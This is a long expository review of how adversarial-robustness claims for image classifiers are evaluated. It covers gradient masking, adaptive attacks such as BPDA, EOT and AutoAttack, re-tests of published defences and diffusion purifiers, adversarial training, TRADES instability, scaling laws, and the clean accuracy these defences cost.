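*Keep It Real* (2025) shows that a failed attack can be weak evidence of robustness. Its tests included a purifier that cleans each image before classification using a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures step by step. One attack left accuracy at 69%, but its perturbations did about as much damage as random noise because the gradients used to compute them carried no usable information. A later attack on this kind of defence used 100 steps of PGD and reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%.

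Evaluators therefore use adaptive attacks, which they design after the defence is complete, knowing how it works. Much of this work is checking whether the model's gradients are reliable.

### Gradients that mislead the attacker

A model can have useless gradients without being more robust. For example, suppose a two-class classifier computes a score s, which is positive when its answer is right, and gives the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For one image s is 2, and an attacker can lower it to −1 within the budget, so an adversarial example exists. The loss, −log of the probability, changes with the score at a rate of −1/(1 + e^s), which is about −0.12 here, and PGD can follow that slope.

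Now the developer multiplies every score by 10. The image scores 20 and the adversarial example scores −10, and every input keeps its label. But the rate of change is now about −0.000000002. In 32-bit arithmetic the probability, 0.999999998, rounds to exactly 1, and the computed gradient is exactly 0. The sign of 0 is 0, so PGD never changes the image, and the model wrongly appears robust. An evaluator can avoid this by attacking the score instead of the loss.

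Tramèr and colleagues found a similar problem in a defence that replaced the usual training loss. The model's largest output was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing all the outputs by a constant doesn't change the labels the model predicts, but it reduced accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. An attack with a loss suited to the model reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) sorted the gradient masking it found in published defences into three types.

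Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because of rounding errors or because the defence includes a step with no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most small changes in brightness leave every digit unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Evaluators run the real defence to get the model's answer but compute the gradient through a smooth substitute, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the defence only cleans the image lightly, they can compute the gradient as if the cleaning step left the image unchanged.

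Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. One defence resized and padded every image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw might not help against the next. Evaluators address this by averaging the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Averaging reduced the resizing defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, although its designers had dismissed an attack on its full range of random patterns as computationally "impossible".

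Gradients vanish or explode when a defence passes the image through a long chain of computations, because the slopes of the steps multiply. Fifty steps with a slope of 0.5 shrink a gradient by a factor of about 10^15, and fifty steps with a slope of 2 enlarge it by about the same factor. Evaluators can rewrite the problem so that the attack searches directly among images that the chain would leave unchanged, or they can use a smooth substitute for the whole chain.

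Rewriting the training set can also cause gradient masking in a network with an ordinary architecture, so data-centric defences need the same checks.

### Results that should make an evaluator suspicious

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking. Each is a result that should not occur if the attack is working properly:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack.
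- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows everything the other does.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack much more successful.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training showed the second sign. Its accuracy was 80% under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% on images made to fool a different model.

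Another defence, which combined several networks through an error-correcting code, had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. This is impossible because an attacker with that budget can turn every image the same uniform grey, which limits robust accuracy to about 10% on ten classes of roughly equal size. Tramèr and colleagues traced the error to a sequence of exponentials and logarithms that should have cancelled out but was numerically unstable. After removing it and adjusting the attack, they reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to under 5%.

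Masking can also be present without any of these signs, so a defence that shows none of them still needs an adaptive attack.

### AutoAttack and the worst result for each input

Designing an attack by hand is slow, and weak settings are a common reason for inflated results. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, addressed this with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings:

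- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-DLR does the same with a loss built from ratios of differences between the model's outputs. Multiplying every output by 10 leaves such a ratio unchanged, so this attack avoids the problem in the example above when there are three or more classes.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
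- Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if it makes the model's scores worse.

Square Attack uses no gradients, so missing or misleading gradients do not affect it, but it is usually less efficient than PGD on an ordinary network. If it fools the model on images where the other three attacks failed, that is also evidence of gradient masking.

The evaluator has to combine the attacks' results input by input. Suppose half the test images show cats and half show dogs, and one attack fools the model on all the cats but none of the dogs, while another does the reverse. Accuracy is 50% under each attack, so the average is also 50%. But an attacker can choose the attack that works on each image, so robust accuracy is 0%. AutoAttack therefore counts an image as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

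In its original evaluation, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than earlier tests for all but one of more than 50 models, often by over ten percentage points (summarised in *AUTO-ART*, Talluri, 2026). It has since become the entry test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard. RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best estimate from any attack, which may be lower (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022).

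AutoAttack is a fixed suite of attacks, so it can't adapt to a new defence. Its developers tested it on four of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied. On two of them, it succeeded only partly, while the hand-designed attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that reject suspicious inputs instead of classifying them.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could fully automate adaptive attacks. AI agents may change this. Talluri reports a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues in which the best agent broke 75% of simplified exercises but 13% of defences taken from real research code. A stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Models have improved a great deal since, so current agents would probably break more.

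### Two conferences' worth of broken defences, and what the original tests missed

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the re-test broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. Four results, all for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), show how much accuracy dropped.

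| Defence | Dataset | Original accuracy | After the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

Designers responded by testing their defences more thoroughly, and by 2020 nearly all new defence papers included an attack described as adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences. Most of these defences had already been through such tests, but the team lowered the accuracy of every one using existing techniques.

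One defence trained several networks together to assign different probabilities to the wrong labels, so that a single perturbation would be less likely to fool them all. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.4% under a small ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. The original evaluation used many attacks, but several were nearly identical to PGD and ran for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues found no reason to expect gradient masking and began by improving PGD's settings.

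| Cumulative change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack added, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the surviving images | 0% |

The original evaluation stopped its attacks before they had finished. One clue in its results was that the ensemble scored 30.4% at a budget of 0.02, higher than an adversarially trained model at 27.8%. The paper did not comment on this.

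The other case, ME-Net, is closer to a data-centric defence. It deletes a large share of each image's pixels at random, fills the gaps by matrix estimation, and trains a network in the standard way on many such reconstructions. New images are reconstructed the same way before classification. The original evaluation used white-box attacks, black-box attacks and two adaptive attacks built for ME-Net. It restarted PGD several times, but at each step computed the gradient for only one random set of deleted pixels. Averaging the gradient over 40 sets reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 35% to 15%, at a budget of 8/255.

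Tramèr and colleagues then attacked ME-Net's network without the reconstruction step and could not reduce its accuracy below 10%. The accuracy of an ordinary network trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images falls to about 0%. Training on altered images had apparently made ME-Net's network slightly robust, although a stronger attack might remove that robustness. The original evaluation could not have detected it because it did not test the network separately from the random processing.

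### Purification and the record up to 2026

Diffusion-based purifiers have had the longest series of re-tests. DiffPure, the best known, adds random noise to an image to drown out any perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. An attacker needs the gradient through dozens of denoising steps. Computing it takes more memory than most computers have, so the original evaluation estimated it with a numerical solver.

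Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the solver with a version of the denoising process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so they could compute its gradient directly. They also found that AutoAttack was the weaker test here, since DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with averaged gradients.

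Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, went further by recomputing the full process step by step, and found errors in every earlier implementation that had attempted this. The most serious error affected MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input image only to guide the denoising. By default, standard software omits the part of the gradient that passes through this guidance, so earlier attackers had almost no gradient to follow.

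The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The classifiers behind the purifiers differ in size between some columns.

| Purifier | Earlier figure | Lee and Kim | Kassis and colleagues, every purification must be correct | Kassis and colleagues, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.38% | 46.84% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| MimicDiffusion | 92.67% | – | 2.73% | 25.78% |

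The last two columns differ because purification is random. Suppose an attacked image fools the classifier after 20% of purifications. A single test will be correct 80% of the time. Ten tests will all be correct only 11% of the time, but a majority vote over ten will be correct 97% of the time. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argued that a single test understates the risk because an attacker can submit the same image again. This objection is fair for a spam filter, which allows endless attempts, but weaker for a system that blocks a user after one failure. Kassis and colleagues used ten purifications for DiffPure and GDMP but 128 for MimicDiffusion, so MimicDiffusion's 2.73% comes from an especially strict test.

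Re-tests of DiffPure with better gradients agree closely. Lee and Kim found 46.84%, *ADBM* (2024) found 45.83%, and Kassis and colleagues found 48.05% when they purified each finished adversarial image only once. The further fall to 17.19% is probably largely due to stricter counting. So DiffPure lost much of its reported robustness but not all, at least under this budget. The majority-vote figure of 39.45%, based on 256 images, has a margin of error of about six points.

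The remaining robustness may depend more on randomness than on purification. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers against an attacker who faces no randomness and concluded that the purifiers mostly avoid effective attacks rather than removing perturbations.

Two papers from 2026 explain why such errors keep occurring. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* shows that diffusion purifiers noticeably change even clean images. The common shortcut of computing gradients as if the purifier did nothing is therefore a poor approximation for them, though it works for blurring or JPEG compression. Consistent with this, Kassis and colleagues found that DiffPure scored 72.27% under majority vote when attacked with the shortcut, but 39.45% with full gradients. *TARO* found that evaluators of another purifier, CLIPure, could have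 used incomplete gradients without noticing, which it calls "accidental gradient masking". The paper, which proposes its own purifier, adds that this doesn't prove such defences ineffective.

Defences other than purifiers also fail when re-tested. Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a 2024 defence built into the classifier, lost most of its reported robustness when other researchers re-tested it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied eleven defences against patches that can hide a person from a detector, and found that adaptive attacks substantially bypass existing defences. Complex or random defences did relatively well, but better tests might still break them, since purifiers also looked strong until evaluators computed their gradients correctly. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025)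 reports attacks that bypassed twelve recent defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the majority of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

### Why adversarial training has held up

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model was one of the two defences that withstood the 2018 re-test. Athalye and colleagues measured its accuracy at 47% and could not refute the original claims. A common explanation is that the training objective already includes the attack, so a model that PGD can easily fool will have a high training loss.

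That can't be the whole explanation, because the same objective has failed with other architectures. In a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs remain, so the loss jumps erratically and its slope at one point is a poor guide to its behaviour nearby. The designers did this deliberately to defeat gradient-based attacks, and reported 50.0% accuracy with adversarial training added. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it using gradients averaged over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

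The PGD attack used in training had been as ineffective as the one used in testing, so the network had been trained on weak adversarial examples. ME-Net and thermometer encoding had the same problem to a lesser degree, and adding either one left the network less robust than adversarial training alone. Adversarially trained ME-Net's accuracy under attack fell from 50% to 32% when re-tested, while the same network with adversarial training alone kept over 40%.

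Adversarial training works when the attack used in training can find strong adversarial examples for the model. It usually can for an ordinary network, because the network's gradients are informative. Informative gradients also make the network's designers more likely to measure its robustness correctly. However, some training settings can cause even an ordinary network to mask its gradients when it is adversarially trained.

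A defence can also survive a re-test and still be weak, because surviving means only that the original claim was accurate. The other defence to survive in 2018, a variant called cascade adversarial training, kept 15% accuracy at half the usual perturbation budget, close to the 16% originally reported.

The protection from adversarial training also doesn't extend far beyond the changes used in training. Kassis and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained classifier that used DiffPure to clean its inputs. Their attack made smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels and reduced accuracy to 0.78%. They limited these changes by a measure of visual similarity instead of a per-pixel limit, so the result doesn't contradict claims of robustness at 8/255.

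### Whether the record is fair to defences

Published breaks could be a biased sample, because researchers are more likely to publish an attack that works than one that fails, and they may choose defences that look weak. The 2018 study is the least exposed to this problem, since it covered every eligible defence at one conference, but there were only nine. If those nine are treated as a random sample, finding masking in seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 40% to 97%.

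Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to represent different ideas, leaving out any they expected to fail in the same way as another. They reported every defence they initially selected, so they did not filter by outcome. Even so, their 100% success rate is not the failure rate of all defences. "Broken" also covers a wide range of results, since one defence fell from 55% to 37% and several fell to zero.

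The way defences were selected for re-testing does not weaken the evidence against any individual one. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied to Tramèr and colleagues and confirmed that the attacks worked. The record justifies little initial trust in a new defence that only its designers have tested, especially one with random or non-differentiable parts.

Another objection is that real attackers rarely know as much as these evaluators. Some defences may well be useful against a less informed attacker. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that one defence, which rebuilds images from patches of clean ones, may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it does so. The attackers in their tests also had limited knowledge, as they knew how a defence generated its randomness but not which values it would draw.

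They argue that a credible threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method and send queries to the model. Details like these can leak, and a company can't easily replace a deployed model each time they do. They also reject artificial limits on computing time, because a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one is no more robust. The successful attack in *Keep It Real* took two days on two high-end graphics processors, which would deter a casual attacker but not a determined one. If a defence depends on secrecy or on the attacker having limited computing power, its designers can still claim robustness under those conditions, but their figure isn't comparable with a white-box result for adversarial training.

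## Adversarial training on benchmarks: robustness, scaling and lost accuracy

The adversarially trained model that held up in the 2018 re-test still mislabelled more than half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. Researchers have since raised the best robust accuracy by about 30 percentage points, and more than half of that gain came after they began adding generated images to the training set. Adversarial training still takes a lot of compute, and it still lowers accuracy on clean images by an amount that depends on the baseline.

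### The training loop and its cost

The algorithm of Mądry and colleagues repeats one cycle. With the usual settings for CIFAR-10, which Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, also use, it runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 128 training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random starting point within the budget of 8/255.
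3. Run ten PGD steps of 2/255 on each image, keeping the network's parameters fixed.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images and its gradient with respect to the parameters.
5. Change the parameters slightly to lower that loss, discard the attacked images and draw the next batch.

Ten steps of 2 brightness levels cover up to 20 levels, and the permitted range is only 16 levels wide, so the attack can reach either end from any starting point. Training typically makes 100 passes through the 50,000 images, so it builds five million attacked images and uses each once. The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change, starts at 0.1 and falls tenfold after 75 passes and again after 90.

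Step 4 treats the attacked image as fixed, even though the attack that produced it depended on the model's parameters. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem. If the attack finds the worst permitted image, then under certain conditions the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at that image. PGD finds only an approximately worst image, so the strength of this justification depends on how close the attack gets to the worst case.

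The first estimate, that adversarial training takes eleven times as much compute as standard training, assumed that every gradient takes the same amount. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted more finely, in units of one forward pass (a single computation of the network's answer). A standard update takes about three units, one for the forward pass and two for the gradients. An attack step takes only two because it needs no gradients for the parameters. Ten attack steps and one update therefore take 23 units, nearly eight times as much as a standard update. The variant that Bartoldson and colleagues used takes 27 units, or nine times as much.

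### TRADES and its weight

That variant is TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019. For an image x with label y, it minimises

CE( f(x), y ) + β · max over δ in Δ of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the network's predicted probabilities differ between the clean and attacked images. The attack therefore tries to change the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction matches the label. The weight β sets how heavily training penalises this change relative to errors on the clean image.

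As an example, two networks might classify an image that has two possible labels. Network A gives the correct label a probability of 90% on the clean image and 45% on the attacked one, so the attack succeeds. Network B gives it 55% and 52%, so the attack fails, but B is barely right on the clean image. With β = 1, A has the lower loss (0.56 against 0.60). With β = 6, B does (0.61 against 2.83). A high β thus favours networks whose predictions are stable under attack but less confident, and these networks are more likely to misclassify difficult clean images.

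Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained networks three times each with Mądry's method and TRADES. On a WideResNet-28-10 (depth 28, width multiplier 10), Mądry's method reached 87.49% clean accuracy and 50.96% under AutoAttack, while TRADES reached 85.35% and 51.88%. The trade-off was worse on the smaller ResNet-18, where TRADES lost 3.3 points of clean accuracy and gained 0.9 points of robustness.

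### How the training can fail

Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images declines while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Test accuracy under attack tends to peak soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and further training then lowers it, whereas extra passes through the data usually do little harm in standard training. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, cite work by Rice and colleagues which found that overfitting hurts test performance more in adversarial than in standard training. Yang and colleagues (2020) found a wide gap between accuracy on attacked training images and accuracy on attacked test images.

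Developers commonly respond to robust overfitting by keeping the version of the network that did best under PGD during training, instead of the final one. Averaging the parameters over many updates also helps, as does softening the labels. Research cited by Gonçalves and colleagues found that training the network to be fully confident in one label often leads to robust overfitting. A larger training set reduces the overfitting because the network sees each image fewer times.

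Single-step training fails more abruptly. Replacing the ten attack steps with one reduces computation from 23 units to five, but the network can then learn to resist that one step without becoming robust. Suppose the loss on an image rises as the attacker changes a pixel by up to 4 levels, then falls again by the time the change reaches 8. A single-step attack measures the slope at 0 and jumps the full 8 levels, where the loss is low. PGD moves 2 levels at a time, so it stops near 4, where the loss is high and the network makes an error. Training on the single-step images does not penalise the high loss near 4.

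When this happens, accuracy under the single-step attack rises towards 100% while accuracy under PGD falls to around zero, sometimes within one pass through the data. This is usually called catastrophic overfitting, and it is a form of gradient masking that training itself produces. Random starting points make it less likely, and checking accuracy under PGD during training lets a developer stop in time. Single-step training can then work reasonably well. RobustBench lists *Fast is better than free* (2020), a single-step method, at 83.34% clean and 43.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 44.04% robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' larger network.

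TRADES can mask gradients even with a ten-step attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained the same network on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed between runs.

| Run | Clean | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
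| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable run is about half as robust as the other, but a developer who relied on PGD would choose it because it has higher accuracy on both clean and PGD-attacked images. The gradient-free Square Attack reveals the problem because it lowers the unstable run's accuracy far more than PGD does.

Li and colleagues then repeated the training ten times for each of several settings. They counted a run as unstable if accuracy under PGD exceeded accuracy under Square Attack by at least eight points. With a learning rate of 0.1, the number of unstable runs out of ten was:

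| Weight β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed the problem for a weight of 3 and a batch of 128, but not for a weight of 1. CIFAR-10 was less prone to it than CIFAR-100.

Li and colleagues attribute this to a conflict in the loss, where the attack pushes the network's answers for clean and attacked images apart while training pulls them together. Training can apparently bring the answers together by making the loss surface so rugged that the attack gets stuck. In some passes through the data, the perturbations helped the network, which classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones. Some runs later recovered on their own. For the others, Li and colleagues suggest using the gradient to estimate how much further the loss could have risen when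 the attack stopped, and adding random noise to the inputs whenever that estimate gets too high.

Their results are a reason to distrust TRADES figures based on PGD alone, especially for models trained with a low weight and small batches. They do not undermine the leading models on RobustBench in the same way, because RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack.

### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

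RobustBench records how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has changed over time under the same test, AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255 (7.9/255 for the 2019 entry). None of the models below was trained on real photographs from outside CIFAR-10.

| Year | Network | Added synthetic images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (Mądry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
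| 2019 (TRADES) | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.20% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 88.54% | 64.25% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Four rows use the same architecture, so the rise from 57% to 71% between them is not due to network size. Training methods also changed, but the added images are the most obvious difference. In 2020, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* reached 65.88% with the same architecture by adding outside photographs, 8.7 points more than without them. A year later, adding a million generated images helped nearly as much.

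The quality of synthetic images seems to matter as much as their number. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reached 63.44% with a WideResNet-28-10 after adding 100 million synthetic images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reached 67.31% with the same architecture and 20 million images from a newer generator.

A generator that learned only from CIFAR-10's training images adds no outside information, so it cannot get round a limit like the one Schmidt and colleagues proved. The gains from generated images therefore suggest that adversarial training on the 50,000 original images had been falling well short of such a limit, perhaps because the network memorised them. Training on generated images is a hybrid of adversarial training and a data-centric defence, as is data pruning followed by adversarial training.

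A later entry appeared to beat the 2024 record. MeanSparse adds a step to a finished robust network that replaces feature values close to their average with the average itself, to erase small perturbations. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a MeanSparse network as the most robust model on CIFAR-10, with 93.60% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench also reports an adaptive attack that uses BPDA to compute gradients through a smooth substitute. Its CIFAR-100 page has a similar correction.

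| Original network | Original, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the apparent gain disappears, and the network scores slightly lower than the one it started from. The best-supported figure for CIFAR-10 is therefore still 73.71%.

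The leaderboard has not changed since. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first on CIFAR-10, and Bunzel noted in July that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. Fewer submissions may partly explain this, so it is weak evidence that nobody has trained a better model.

### What more data and computation would achieve

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why robustness on CIFAR-10 remained so difficult when the best standard models label almost every clean image correctly. One possibility was that adversarial training had been done at too small a scale. They tested this with 238 training runs, varying the network's size (6 million to 316 million parameters), the number of synthetic images (5 million to 100 million) and the quality of those images.

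They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. A lower score is better, and 0 means the statistics match. Their seven generators had scores from 35.54 to 1.65. In nearly all cases a network saw each image only once, so the results reflect the value of new images rather than repeated ones.

The main formula predicts the loss on attacked test images. With the exponents renamed and the terms rearranged, it is

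L = A / Nᵃ + B · (1 + F)^q / Dᵇ + E · (1 + F)^p

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and F their FID. The remaining letters are constants that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The last term is a minimum that neither a larger network nor more data can lower. Image quality affects both how much extra data helps and how high that minimum is. With perfect images, F is 0 and the formula reduces to one that researchers already used for language models.

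The fitted floor is 0.48 for perfect images and 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76, so generating more of the imperfect images does not lower their floor to 0.48. To check the formula, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted it without the results from two of the generators, and it still predicted those results accurately.

The formula can also be used to work out how to divide computation between network size and dataset size. For good images, the best network size grows roughly as computation to the power 0.48 and the best dataset size as computation to the power 0.52. A developer with 100 times the computation should therefore use a network about nine times as large and about eleven times as many images. In a related fit for the worst generator, much more of the added computation should go to the network, because additional poor images help less.

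These recommendations worked when Bartoldson and colleagues tried them. The 2023 record holder had 267 million parameters, too many for its training budget according to the formula. With the same budget, a network with 79 million parameters trained on more images scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. Another network trained on synthetic images alone reached 71.7%.

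The largest run produced the 73.71% model. Its synthetic dataset held 300 million different images, and training drew on them 500 million times, with one real CIFAR-10 image mixed in for every seven synthetic ones. The run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, a very large number for sorting thumbnail-sized pictures into ten classes.

Extending the curves, Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect images. They put human performance at about 90% too, and reaching it would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, close to a billion times the computation of their largest run. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the high-end processors available in 2024.

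The forecast of a plateau is less certain than the advice on budgets, because it extrapolates eight or nine orders of magnitude beyond the results and uses a formula with a built-in floor on the loss. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simpler curve with no floor. For images with an FID of 1.76 and 10²⁵ operations, that curve predicts a loss of 0.50, which is below the floor of about 0.55 in the two more detailed formulas. It is therefore unclear from the data alone whether a floor exists. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations also assumes present methods, and a more efficient training algorithm would change it.

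### When people misread the attacked images

A small test with people independently supports the idea of a limit. AutoAttack fooled the 73.71% model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label the attacked versions of those images. The people were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 44% of the time. Each person's accuracy was at least 21% lower on the attacked images than on the same images without the attack.

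Assuming people would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore concluded that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their original labels. A perturbation within 8/255 can make a blurry 32-by-32 image of a horse look more like another animal, but the benchmark still counts "horse" as the correct label.

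That tenth is probably an overestimate, because the participants also mislabelled some of the clean versions, which accounts for three or four points of their 9.5% error. Using a stricter rule, Bartoldson and colleagues counted 727 images as invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most participants made the same mistake as the network.

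Removing the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%, so the best network is still about 17 points behind. The human figure is imprecise because it comes from only three participants, who belonged to the team that ran the study. The results apply to images made by attacking one very robust network. Perturbations aimed at an undefended network usually look like faint noise to people who have time to study them.

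A larger survey supports the narrower point that a change of 8/255 is visible. Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people photographs of birds, some of them attacked, and asked which had been altered. Participants identified more than 80% of the images attacked at 8/255 but nearly always missed changes of 1/255. They had seen examples beforehand, so they knew what to look for, and noticing an alteration is different from misidentifying the bird. Even so, the usual budget allows some attacks that change what people see, so 100% is the wrong target for robust accuracy on this benchmark.

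In preliminary results, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks during adversarial training can also create invalid images, so the network may learn to attach the original label to a picture that no longer shows the object.

### How much clean accuracy it costs

Papers on robustness usually report a model's clean accuracy without giving a standard model's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel's VanillaBench adds that comparison for 186 models from RobustBench, nearly all adversarially trained. It compares them with the best standard model on public leaderboards, the median of those leaderboard models, the median of the top ten, the best model available when the robust one came out, and a standard model with the same architecture. The table gives the average difference in percentage points.

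| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Against the best | Against the median | Same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 |

The measured loss of accuracy depends on the baseline, which differs between the columns. A company that could deploy any model would give up the difference in accuracy between the best standard model and the robust one it chose, which is nearly 18 points on ImageNet. Part of that gap exists because the best standard model is much larger or uses a better architecture than most robust ones. Comparing models with the same architecture removes that part and comes closer to measuring the accuracy lost to adversarial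 training itself.

Only 90 of the 184 models that Bunzel matched have a published standard accuracy for exactly the same architecture. The other 94 rely on a proxy, a related network with a known score. For WideResNet-70-16, the proxy is the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, at 95.34%. This is lower than the 96.00% that Bunzel lists for WideResNet-28-10, so the proxy probably understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training. The 2023 model with 93.25% clean accuracy is 2.1 points below the proxy and 6.3 below the best standard model.

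With exact matches only, the average gaps range from 4.0 points for the ℓ2 budget to 14.0 for CIFAR-100, though the CIFAR-100 figure is based on only ten models. The main CIFAR-10 figure hardly changes, at 7.9 points. Some of the paper's figure captions contradict its tables. One gives 64% as the maximum clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models, but their average in the tables is 87.49%.

Even an exact match does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the standard networks in VanillaBench come from other projects with their own training methods, and many of the robust ones were trained on millions of extra images. Training one architecture both ways on the same data gives a cleaner comparison. Redgrave and Czajka did this with a WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and found 93.55% clean accuracy after standard training and 83.85% after adversarial training, a loss of 9.7 points.

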